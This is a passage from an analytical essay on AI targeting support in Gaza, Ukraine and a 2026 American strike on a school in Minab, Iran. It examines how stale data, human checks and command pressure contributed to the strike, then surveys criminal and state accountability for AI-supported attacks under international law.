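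Kahn and colleagues blur two of these causes when they equate accepted confidence levels with rules of engagement. How sure an officer must be that a man is a militant is a separate question from how many of his neighbours may die with him, and an army could be strict about the first and lax about the second. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point in The National (2024), saying that if things were going wrong, people had "the wrong rules" and the machines were not malfunctioning.

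But the rules and the software can't be entirely separated. In earlier wars, officers built each case by hand and targeted only a few dozen senior men. Permission to kill 15 bystanders per target does limited damage when there are forty targets, and the army could hardly have applied it to tens of thousands without a program to supply the names. Automation also let the army do this without anyone deciding how many people to target in total. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made.

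The experiments with Israeli personnel found no sign that they deferred to AI, but if officers had orders to treat Lavender's output as a decision, their private scepticism would have protected nobody. B. trusted the machine more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and didn't describe himself as deceived by it. He said that its coldness made the work easier.

### What 2025 and 2026 added on Gaza

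Later findings have revealed more about the demand for targets than about the software's accuracy. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and described how faulty data or algorithms could cause errors in target selection.

In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972, November 2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, summarised the findings in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026). By this account, 48 hours into the bombing, the chief of staff told the cabinet that his forces had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it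 wasn't 5,000. When the general replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu told him to flatten buildings anyway. By the 35th day, the army had announced 15,000 targets, or about one every three and a half minutes.

If the exchange took place as reported, political pressure to exceed the approved list came first, and the software then helped the army do so. That would make the permissions seem even more important. It would also be hard to blame automation bias for strikes that a head of government had demanded before any program nominated the targets.

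Legal criticism has also grown stronger. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German outlet Netzpolitik, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That finding is only as reliable as the facts it rests on, which still come largely from anonymous officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

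### Ukraine: scarce shells and scarce people

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's forces faced a different kind of pressure. They had to hold a very long front with too few soldiers and shells, often against guns that moved soon after firing. Finding and hitting these guns faster could save the people they were shelling.

Kahn and colleagues name three Ukrainian decision support systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data, let staff search it, and offer algorithmic recommendations. Delta is a shared digital map that shows units what drones, satellites and people on the ground have reported. GIS Arta helps match a reported target with a gun crew that can reach it. Crews use Kropyva on tablets for maps and firing calculations.

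Suppose a drone films a howitzer at the edge of a wood. The position appears on the map, software suggests the nearest battery with ammunition, and an officer approves the shot. The program could have mistaken a decoy or a farm vehicle for the gun, but the officer may be able to check by looking at the video. An officer can't check whether someone belongs to an armed group in the same way. Twenty seconds could be enough to recognise a howitzer in an open field but too short to judge a name that a program has inferred from phone records, so the value of a minimum time per target would differ greatly between the two wars. Visual checks help less when the target is a building in an occupied town, where Ukrainian officers would face the same questions as the colonel with the bakery.

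A shortage of munitions can protect civilians or endanger them. A battery with 30 shells and a hundred possible targets has a good reason to drop the doubtful ones. But it also has to rank the targets, and if nobody has time to question the software's ranking, that ranking determines who gets hit. Three Israeli officers told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones, and E. said it stopped attacking such men mainly to keep bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. So concern for stocks first made each strike more destructive and later ended that type of strike. The IDF says that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that its aircraft calculate release points for the rest.

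Fighting in self-defence doesn't relax the rules on targeting. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to verify targets and to review new weapons and methods of warfare. Israel has not joined the protocol and is bound by customary law. An invasion does affect which checks are feasible, since a gun that has just fired may be gone in five minutes.

The role of Ukraine's lawyers is much less clear. A description of what Delta does cannot show whether anyone reviewed it under Article 36, whether a legal adviser sees targets in towns before a strike, or how software updates are approved. The evidence on these points is too thin to judge whether the checks held. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) studied the war as one of three main cases, alongside Gaza and the American Project Maven. They caution that it is often hard to identify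 the technology inside such systems, and hard to know without privileged access what part the software played in a particular use of force.

The short account by Kahn and colleagues, from May 2026, also gives no error rate or time per check to compare with the Israeli figures. This doesn't show that Ukraine's checks held, because officers defending their own country have less reason to take complaints to a reporter, and governments that supply the weapons have less reason to ask questions. Ukraine signed the A Coruña principles, and the most useful information it could share under them is how often its officers reject the software's proposals, with separate figures for the open front and for towns where civilians still live.

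## Did the checks hold? The Iran war and the Minab school strike

Much more is publicly known about one American strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles appear to have hit where planners aimed them. American records still listed the building as a military site, and nobody corrected the entry before the launch.

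### Maven on the first day

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield during the campaign. Officers could ask for lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. Maven also proposed which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munitions. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" and that commanders could now go from identifying a target to attacking it in a single program.

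Reports differ on what the language model Claude contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reporting that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scans and summarises documents. All three could describe the same software, because a model that summarises the files also affects which sites look important. The day before the strikes began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Claude's maker, Anthropic.

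The most detailed account of the first day comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's findings, though its headline overstates them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after an order in the last days of February for an extensive assault. Maven cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

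By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and claimed that all were legitimate military targets. Four weeks earlier, the New York Times had reported that the US military's own preliminary inquiry blamed American forces for hitting a school.

### An illustration: minutes per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people work at once and staff prepare lists of fixed targets long before a war. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the list or for how long, so the staffing figures below are invented.

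Suppose 20 teams, each with an intelligence analyst and a lawyer, did nothing but review files around the clock. If they received the final list 72 hours before the first strike, they would have about 86 minutes for each target. With 24 hours, they would have 29 minutes, and five teams would have only seven minutes in the same period. Half an hour is probably enough to compare a new satellite image with an old one if the new image is already on file. Seven minutes might not be, particularly if the lawyer also has to read a damage estimate. So the number of targets doesn't by itself prove that a proper check was impossible. That depends largely on how early the list was settled and how many people were assigned to question it.

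Bloomberg found that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had cut its civilian harm mitigation team from ten people to one. If each person worked twelve hours a day for three days, a team of ten could spend about 22 minutes reviewing each target, while one person could spend about two.

A lone specialist could concentrate on the targets closest to homes, schools and clinics. If that left 100 files instead of 1,000, each would again get about 22 minutes. But this depends on knowing which targets are close to a school, and the database didn't show the school at Minab.

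### A school on former base land

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's parallel armed force. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, puts the school less than 100 yards from the naval installation.

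Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the base was still an active cruise missile base, according to Štandard's *US Investigation Into Strike on Iranian School Nears Completion* (2026). With an accurate record, planners would therefore have removed one building from the target list, but they would also have had to ask what strikes on the rest of the base might do to several hundred people next door, and whether those strikes could wait until the children had gone home.

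The strike fell on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes how staff learned of the bombing of Tehran, which began around 9:40 a.m., and called parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. According to witness and press accounts collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, the first missile hit between about 11:16 and 11:30, and a second hit soon afterwards. The principal had moved some of the children to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that area too. Some reports mention a third strike.

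Other missiles or bombs hit the base, and Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight impact sites across the compound and the school. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded within days that the school was probably hit in a precision attack on the complex, possibly based on outdated information. A stray missile would have been a different kind of failure, which checks on target lists could not have prevented.

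Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The Associated Press gives Airwars' upper estimate as 168, with between 95 and 111 people injured. Iranian officials initially spoke of at least 175 deaths. In April an Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, counting 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a foetus. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutor's count, perhaps because someone mistook the earlier total of 168 for the number of children. A figure near 157 is the most reliable, because the number of named victims and the revised official toll are so close.

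### How the correction got lost

The mistake began with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the American military. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that the agency's "target coding" labelled the school building a military target, and that officers at Central Command used its outdated data to create the coordinates. It is less clear what kind of military site they thought it was. One source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the records identified the building as a factory and an approved target, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

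In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office criticised long-standing weaknesses in the system.

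The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, its age alone doesn't explain the mistake. Bloomberg reports that a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, so an image from 2019 should have shown them too. Either nobody looked closely at the image, or nobody checked whether the label still matched it.

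That failure could have happened without AI. Outdated CIA maps also led to the bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, and the New York Times quotes George Tenet, the agency's director at the time, telling Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

### Which later checks could have caught it?

Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them. When its data are old, they are supposed to look at newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images. Officials familiar with the preliminary findings told the New York Times in March that it was still unclear why nobody had double-checked the data. This may be partly because the DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. The entry on a naval site in Minab could easily have gone unnoticed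 for years, until the president made the navy a top priority and planners needed the entry immediately.

In July, CNN's sources gave an explanation that placed more blame on commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that outdated intelligence needed rechecking. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

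American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command started the process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

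A no-strike list normally protects a school, but only if someone has added the school to it. Wes Bryant led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office set up at the direction of Congress in 2022. He told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work on updating such lists.

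Hegseth's orders cut civilian harm staff across the department by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. We can't tell whether Central Command's former team of ten would have found the school, since people with more time had missed it in earlier years. But its members would have been looking for civilians, and so would have had much more reason to notice a football pitch than an intelligence officer who opens the same file to confirm a naval target.

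### How much of the cause was AI?

The first accounts attributed the error to people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources thought AI might have prevented it. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have rechecked the list in the day or two before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it isn't clear that anybody did. Reuters later found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

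On this view, the armed forces used too little AI, or used it for the wrong job. That is plausible, since comparing thousands of images with thousands of public listings is dull work that software does quickly, but nobody ran that check. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Those figures are old and concern a different task, so they can't show whether a directory search would have worked at Minab, but they do suggest testing such a tool before anyone relies on it.

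CNN's account also puts only a small share of the blame on AI. If commanders bypassed the alerts, the software produced the right warning and people overrode it. This is the reverse of automation bias. It isn't quite algorithm aversion either, because the commanders may have accepted that the records were old but decided that checking would take too long. The alerts may not have used AI, since a program can recognise an old record from its date alone. AI could still have contributed to the rush. When software plans strikes in minutes, verification becomes the slowest part of the process, and a commander under pressure will be tempted to cut it.

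Bloomberg's account gives AI a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that Maven took the mislabelled site from military records and included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted these recommendations too much, and some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't. That would be an error of omission, the kind that the West Point experiment couldn't detect. The label dated from the early 2010s, and its appearance in a list that Maven had just produced may also have made it look more reliable to an officer who might otherwise have questioned it.

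The CNN and Bloomberg accounts can both be true if the alerts and the recommendations appeared in different programs. Senior commanders could have dismissed the warnings in one, while staff later in the process saw an entry with no warning in the other. If the alerts were in Maven, the accounts are harder to reconcile. Staff could hardly complain that Maven had flagged nothing, unless they expected a warning that the building looked like a school rather than just a notice that the file was old. The published reports don't settle this, but the internal inquiry presumably could.

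Palantir denies that its software was at fault, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that partly supports this, attributing the strike to old data that passed through Maven without verification rather than to a language model. Palantir is right that it didn't classify the school as a naval building. But on Sari and Evans' reading of the law, a commander may rely on a system only with good reason to believe that it performs the particular task well enough. If checking the intelligence was never Maven's task, nobody at Central Command had a good reason to assume that the intelligence had been checked just because Maven raised no warning.

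Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's reporting is consistent with that, and no one has produced evidence that Maven ordered the strike. Even if he is right, that doesn't show how much the person contributed. An officer given the wrong label, an old image and a recommendation to attack could approve the strike in good conscience without adding anything to the machine's assessment.

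A rough way to judge AI's role in the strike is to imagine the same war without Maven. The strike could well have happened anyway, because the school would still have been in the database as a military site and the base would still have been worth attacking. With slower planning, though, Central Command would probably have hit fewer targets on the first day. It might have had more time to examine the Minab target, or left it until later, when the school was closed. On the present evidence, AI probably made it easier to act on the mistake without checking, but didn't create it. If CNN's sources are right, the decision to bypass the alerts mattered more than anything the software did.

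### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), relaying a further Bloomberg report, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. Palantir said part of the new function is to find errors that "human review missed".

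These changes show that such a check was technically possible soon after the strike, which may raise the standard for what counts as feasible next time. The earlier version was not necessarily defective, since manufacturers often add safety features after an accident they didn't cause.

The benefit will depend on who investigates the flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian buildings. The software flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49. At half an hour each, investigating the 65 flags would take about 33 hours, or nearly three twelve-hour days for one civilian harm specialist. The software would also miss four civilian buildings, and staff might trust those entries more than before because the system had checked them. These error rates are invented too, as neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published real ones.

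Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If it finds a school, someone has to enter the change there, or the next planner may start from the same wrong label. That step failed in 2019. The changes also address Bloomberg's account more directly than CNN's. A commander who bypassed one alert for speed can bypass a better one, unless the new procedure blocks approval of a flagged target until someone resolves the flag. The public descriptions don't include such a block or any restoration of Central Command's civilian harm team.

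### The UN's finding and the missing report

A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. EconoTimes reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to call this the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

Human Rights Watch had reached a related conclusion in March, when its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said in *Iran* (2026) that the reported findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The organisation distinguishes such a violation from a war crime, which requires a person to have acted deliberately or recklessly. The difference between the two press accounts matters here because somebody who read a warning and ignored it to save time looks closer to reckless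 than somebody who wrongly believed that Maven had checked the file. Who could be liable in either case is a separate question.

The Pentagon's own inquiry might establish which it was. Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. Cohen's sources say nobody then ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence. They called this omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. One of them blamed "damage control", recalling that the DIA's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted the president and that its director had later lost his job. A US official told CNN instead that an independent investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage.

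That general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. The official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed further examination. The history of the database makes this believable, but it doesn't explain why Central Command also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while its forces were still attacking Iran and others could have used the lessons immediately. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

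Members of Congress have pressed for answers since March, when more than 120 Democrats asked Hegseth how the military was limiting civilian casualties and what part AI played in choosing targets. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a July letter in which Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings within a week. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress hadn't received enough information.

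The questions now extend beyond the Minab strike. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow requested, by the 26th, a publication date for the Pentagon's report on the strike. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) also covered the plan. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, lists questions about the use of AI in targeting and the remaining protections for civilians.

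The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December. President Trump's spokeswoman said in March that he would accept its findings, but in the summer he said he doubted a conclusive report was possible. Even a good account of Minab would cover only one of more than 13,000 targets. To learn whether it was an isolated case, Congress would also need to know how many other targets carried the same warning about old intelligence, and how many of those were rechecked before the strike.

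## Can anyone be held to account for an AI-supported strike?

A full public report on the Minab strike could support several findings: that the United States broke the law, that a particular officer committed a crime, that a general failed to control subordinates, or that someone did their job badly and should be dismissed. Each finding needs different evidence, and proving one doesn't prove the others.

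A state is responsible only if conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. SIPRI (2022), a research institute in Stockholm, treats breach and attribution as separate questions in its work on autonomous weapons. Attribution is easier to establish than breach when armed forces carry out the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. An army is a state organ, so its attack is attributable to the state whether an officer or the program chose the target. Finding a court is harder, because states usually have to consent to being sued. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranians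 killed, without admitting liability.

Criminal guilt belongs to individuals, and a prosecutor has to prove both the forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind. Under command responsibility, a court can hold superiors criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control.

Military discipline and administrative inquiries have a much lower threshold. Carelessness or a breach of procedure can be enough, and penalties range from a reprimand to loss of command. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime, because it concluded that they had not meant to attack a hospital.

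### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines war crimes in detail, although the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, applies the statute's rules to people who trust a machine too much. The article is about autonomous weapons, but in one of its scenarios a person must approve each target, much as the colonel does.

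The forbidden conduct is directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Because the definition concerns the attack and not its outcome, civilian deaths alone don't prove the crime, and an attack can be criminal even if it kills nobody.

The prosecutor must then prove the mental element. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists, such as that a building is civilian. The colonel meant to bomb this building, but a colonel who believed it housed a command post did not know it was civilian and did not mean to attack civilians.

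Much of the argument is about recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. In 2009 ICC judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba read Article 30 as requiring near certainty, which excludes recklessness. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I counts reckless attacks on civilians as "wilful", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed it. An officer could therefore be convicted in one court and acquitted in another for the same conduct. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions how much weight such rulings deserve, since states keep the main responsibility for trying wartime offences.

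At the bakery program's looser setting, only 31 per cent of nominations were correct. A colonel who knew this and approved one without checking it would be taking a terrible risk, but a 69 per cent chance of error is well short of near certainty. Approving a batch is harder to judge. An officer might approve forty names without checking them, from a list that is 90 per cent correct, the figure reported for Lavender. If the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is about 1.5 per cent, so the officer can be almost sure of attacking at least one civilian, without knowing which one. A prosecutor might argue that this is awareness of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the officer never meant any civilian to be the object of an attack, and it is unclear who would win.

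Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, turn to the law on accessories for a way round the problem. In 2014 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga of knowingly contributing to a group's crimes in the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this reasoning to people who knowingly rely on software that makes unlawful attacks more likely, which they call a "digital co-perpetrator". But Katanga helped people who shared a criminal purpose, and software has no purpose. The precedent is therefore much better suited to an officer who keeps supplying names to a unit known to ignore the law than to one who trusts a faulty score.

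### Honest mistakes

Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the mental element. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may doubt the honesty of a very unreasonable one. The mistake must also matter to the crime, so someone who meant to kill one civilian and killed another has no defence.

The rules on targeting are stricter than the Statute. Sari and Evans read them to mean that a mistaken commander avoids a violation only if the mistake was both honest and reasonable. An officer who carelessly but sincerely believes a faulty file can therefore put the state in breach of the law without committing a crime under the Statute. Many AI-supported mistakes would probably be honest but unreasonable in this way.

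Under a footnote to the ICC's Elements of Crimes, a person is guilty of launching a disproportionate attack only if they actually judged that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Coco concludes that an officer who leaves this judgement to a machine probably hasn't made it. A colonel who thinks hard about the civilian harm and approves an excessive strike is then more exposed to prosecution than one who never thinks about it.

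Tim McFarland, a legal scholar whom Coco discusses, has proposed treating wilful blindness as knowledge, which would cover an officer who strongly suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. No ICC judgment had adopted this approach by 2023. National legislatures have more freedom and could criminalise gross negligence in verifying a target.

### The duty to prevent and punish

Under Article 28, a military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew of them, or should have known in the circumstances, and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution. The "should have known" standard is much easier to meet than the one in Article 30, so the doctrine appeals to lawyers worried about AI.

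Scharf and Bazzy propose treating decision support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to see that they were properly designed and tested, watch how they performed, and intervene when they went wrong, while any punishment would fall on the people responsible. This is a sensible description of good command, but Coco identifies a problem with it as criminal law. On the orthodox view, subordinates must be human beings who have committed a crime. A program can't commit a crime, and an officer who made an honest mistake hasn't committed one. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias would count a forbidden act as the subordinate's crime even if nobody had a guilty mind, but Coco found no support for this in practice or case law.

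The doctrine is still useful at an AI-supported headquarters. If analysts knowingly submit civilian homes as targets and their general ignores complaints about it, the general can be liable in the ordinary way.

### One wrong approval, three versions

Suppose the building turns out to have been only a bakery, with nobody upstairs, and the strike kills both bakers.

In one version, the screen showed a warning that the newest image was seven months old, and the colonel dismissed it. A prosecutor would have to show what the colonel believed after seeing the warning. If the colonel concluded that the building was almost certainly only a bakery and approved the strike anyway, that would be a war crime. More likely, the colonel thought the file might be wrong and didn't want to wait two hours for another drone flight. That is recklessness, so a conviction is possible under the Yugoslav tribunal's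 standard but doubtful at the ICC. The colonel's defence would be stronger if the same warning appeared on nearly every file, because staff would have learned to ignore it. Neither the colonel's state of mind nor the frequency of the warnings would help the state much, because another flight was feasible and nobody ordered it. A disciplinary board could easily find fault for the same reason.

If there had been no warning, and the colonel had sincerely believed a complete file and a score of 0.91, there would be no crime. Whether there was a breach would depend on why the colonel relied on the program. If testers had shown that it worked in towns like this one and staff had considered the other available evidence, perhaps nobody broke the law, and the families would have no legal claim based on a breach. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states rather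 than individuals would answer for harm by autonomous weapons. A version that covered advisory software and honest mistakes could compensate the bakers' families without anyone proving guilt. If nobody had tested the program in towns, the state would probably be in breach, and an inquiry should look at whoever put it into service and whoever decided what it would flag.

In the last version the colonel had no time to look. If the enemy brigade was about to shell a village, fewer precautions were feasible and the strike may have been lawful. If time was short because headquarters had assigned forty files for the next ten minutes, that is no excuse. The colonel also knew that nobody had checked this file, so recklessness is easier to prove here than in a dispute about what a technical warning meant. The general who set the pace could face discipline, and could be criminally liable for ordering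 attacks without regard to whether the targets were civilian. A command responsibility charge against the general would probably fail at the ICC, because the colonel's recklessness wouldn't be a crime there.

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would change that outcome with a rebuttable presumption of recklessness. A commander who authorised high-risk decision support, or failed to prevent its use, would be liable unless able to show due diligence. This is attractive because commanders have far better access to the evidence than prosecutors do. But the ICC would need more than a new judicial interpretation to adopt the proposal, because Article 67 of the Statute protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof, and recklessness is not enough under the Bemba reading of Article 30.

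Coco suggests that legislators consider negligence or even strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability as foreign to international criminal law. A national offence of grossly negligent verification seems to fit the colonel with forty files better, because it punishes what the colonel did wrong. It might also change behaviour. Some experiments found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions, though Coco notes that other researchers dispute this.

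### Is there a responsibility gap?

The criminal law doesn't reach some people who are at fault. Some philosophers see a further problem, called a responsibility gap, in which nobody may be at fault. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, so it would be unfair to blame either of them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that programmers can't fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does if they couldn't foresee it, especially if they warned the buyer of this risk. He added that the officer who sends the weapon out doesn't choose its targets, and that punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Since Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths it causes, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

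One reply is that the danger an AI system poses can be foreseeable even when its individual errors are not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about civil liability for AI agents. Liability generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so the unpredictability is part of the risk that the deployer accepted. In the case of a strike, anyone could have foreseen that the program would sometimes mistake civilian buildings for military ones, even if nobody foresaw that it would mistake a particular bakery for a command post.

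People also made choices at every stage. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, divide them into developers, users and the often forgotten "integrators", who fit a system into an organisation and explain each group's needs to the other. They write about the decision to go to war, but the division works for targeting too. Here, a developer assumed that shops are empty at night, somebody bought the program without testing it in a town, somebody else set the cut-off, an integrator decided what the screen would show, and the colonel signed. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), an openly partisan paper, goes further by arguing that approving commanders, company engineers and legislators who authorise military aid all retain personal moral responsibility. That seems right about whose conduct we may examine, but how much blame each person deserves depends on what they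 knew and could have changed.

Sparrow's argument depends on no person choosing the target, so it doesn't apply as it stands to advisory software, because the colonel could have refused. Villar would answer that the colonel had this power only in name. If so, the colonel may deserve less blame, but the people who designed or accepted such a system deserve more, so there is still no gap in responsibility.

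An accountability gap remains if everyone acted reasonably and the bakers died anyway. Heller, in his defence of autonomous weapons, points out that soldiers also make honest mistakes that nobody is criminally liable for, so machines are a special concern only if they widen this gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that we shouldn't accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that human and machine errors are now too entangled to compare neatly. Bo wants accountability for the errors of the whole system, including its decision support. This is a good reason to investigate everyone involved, but a court must still establish each person's guilt separately.

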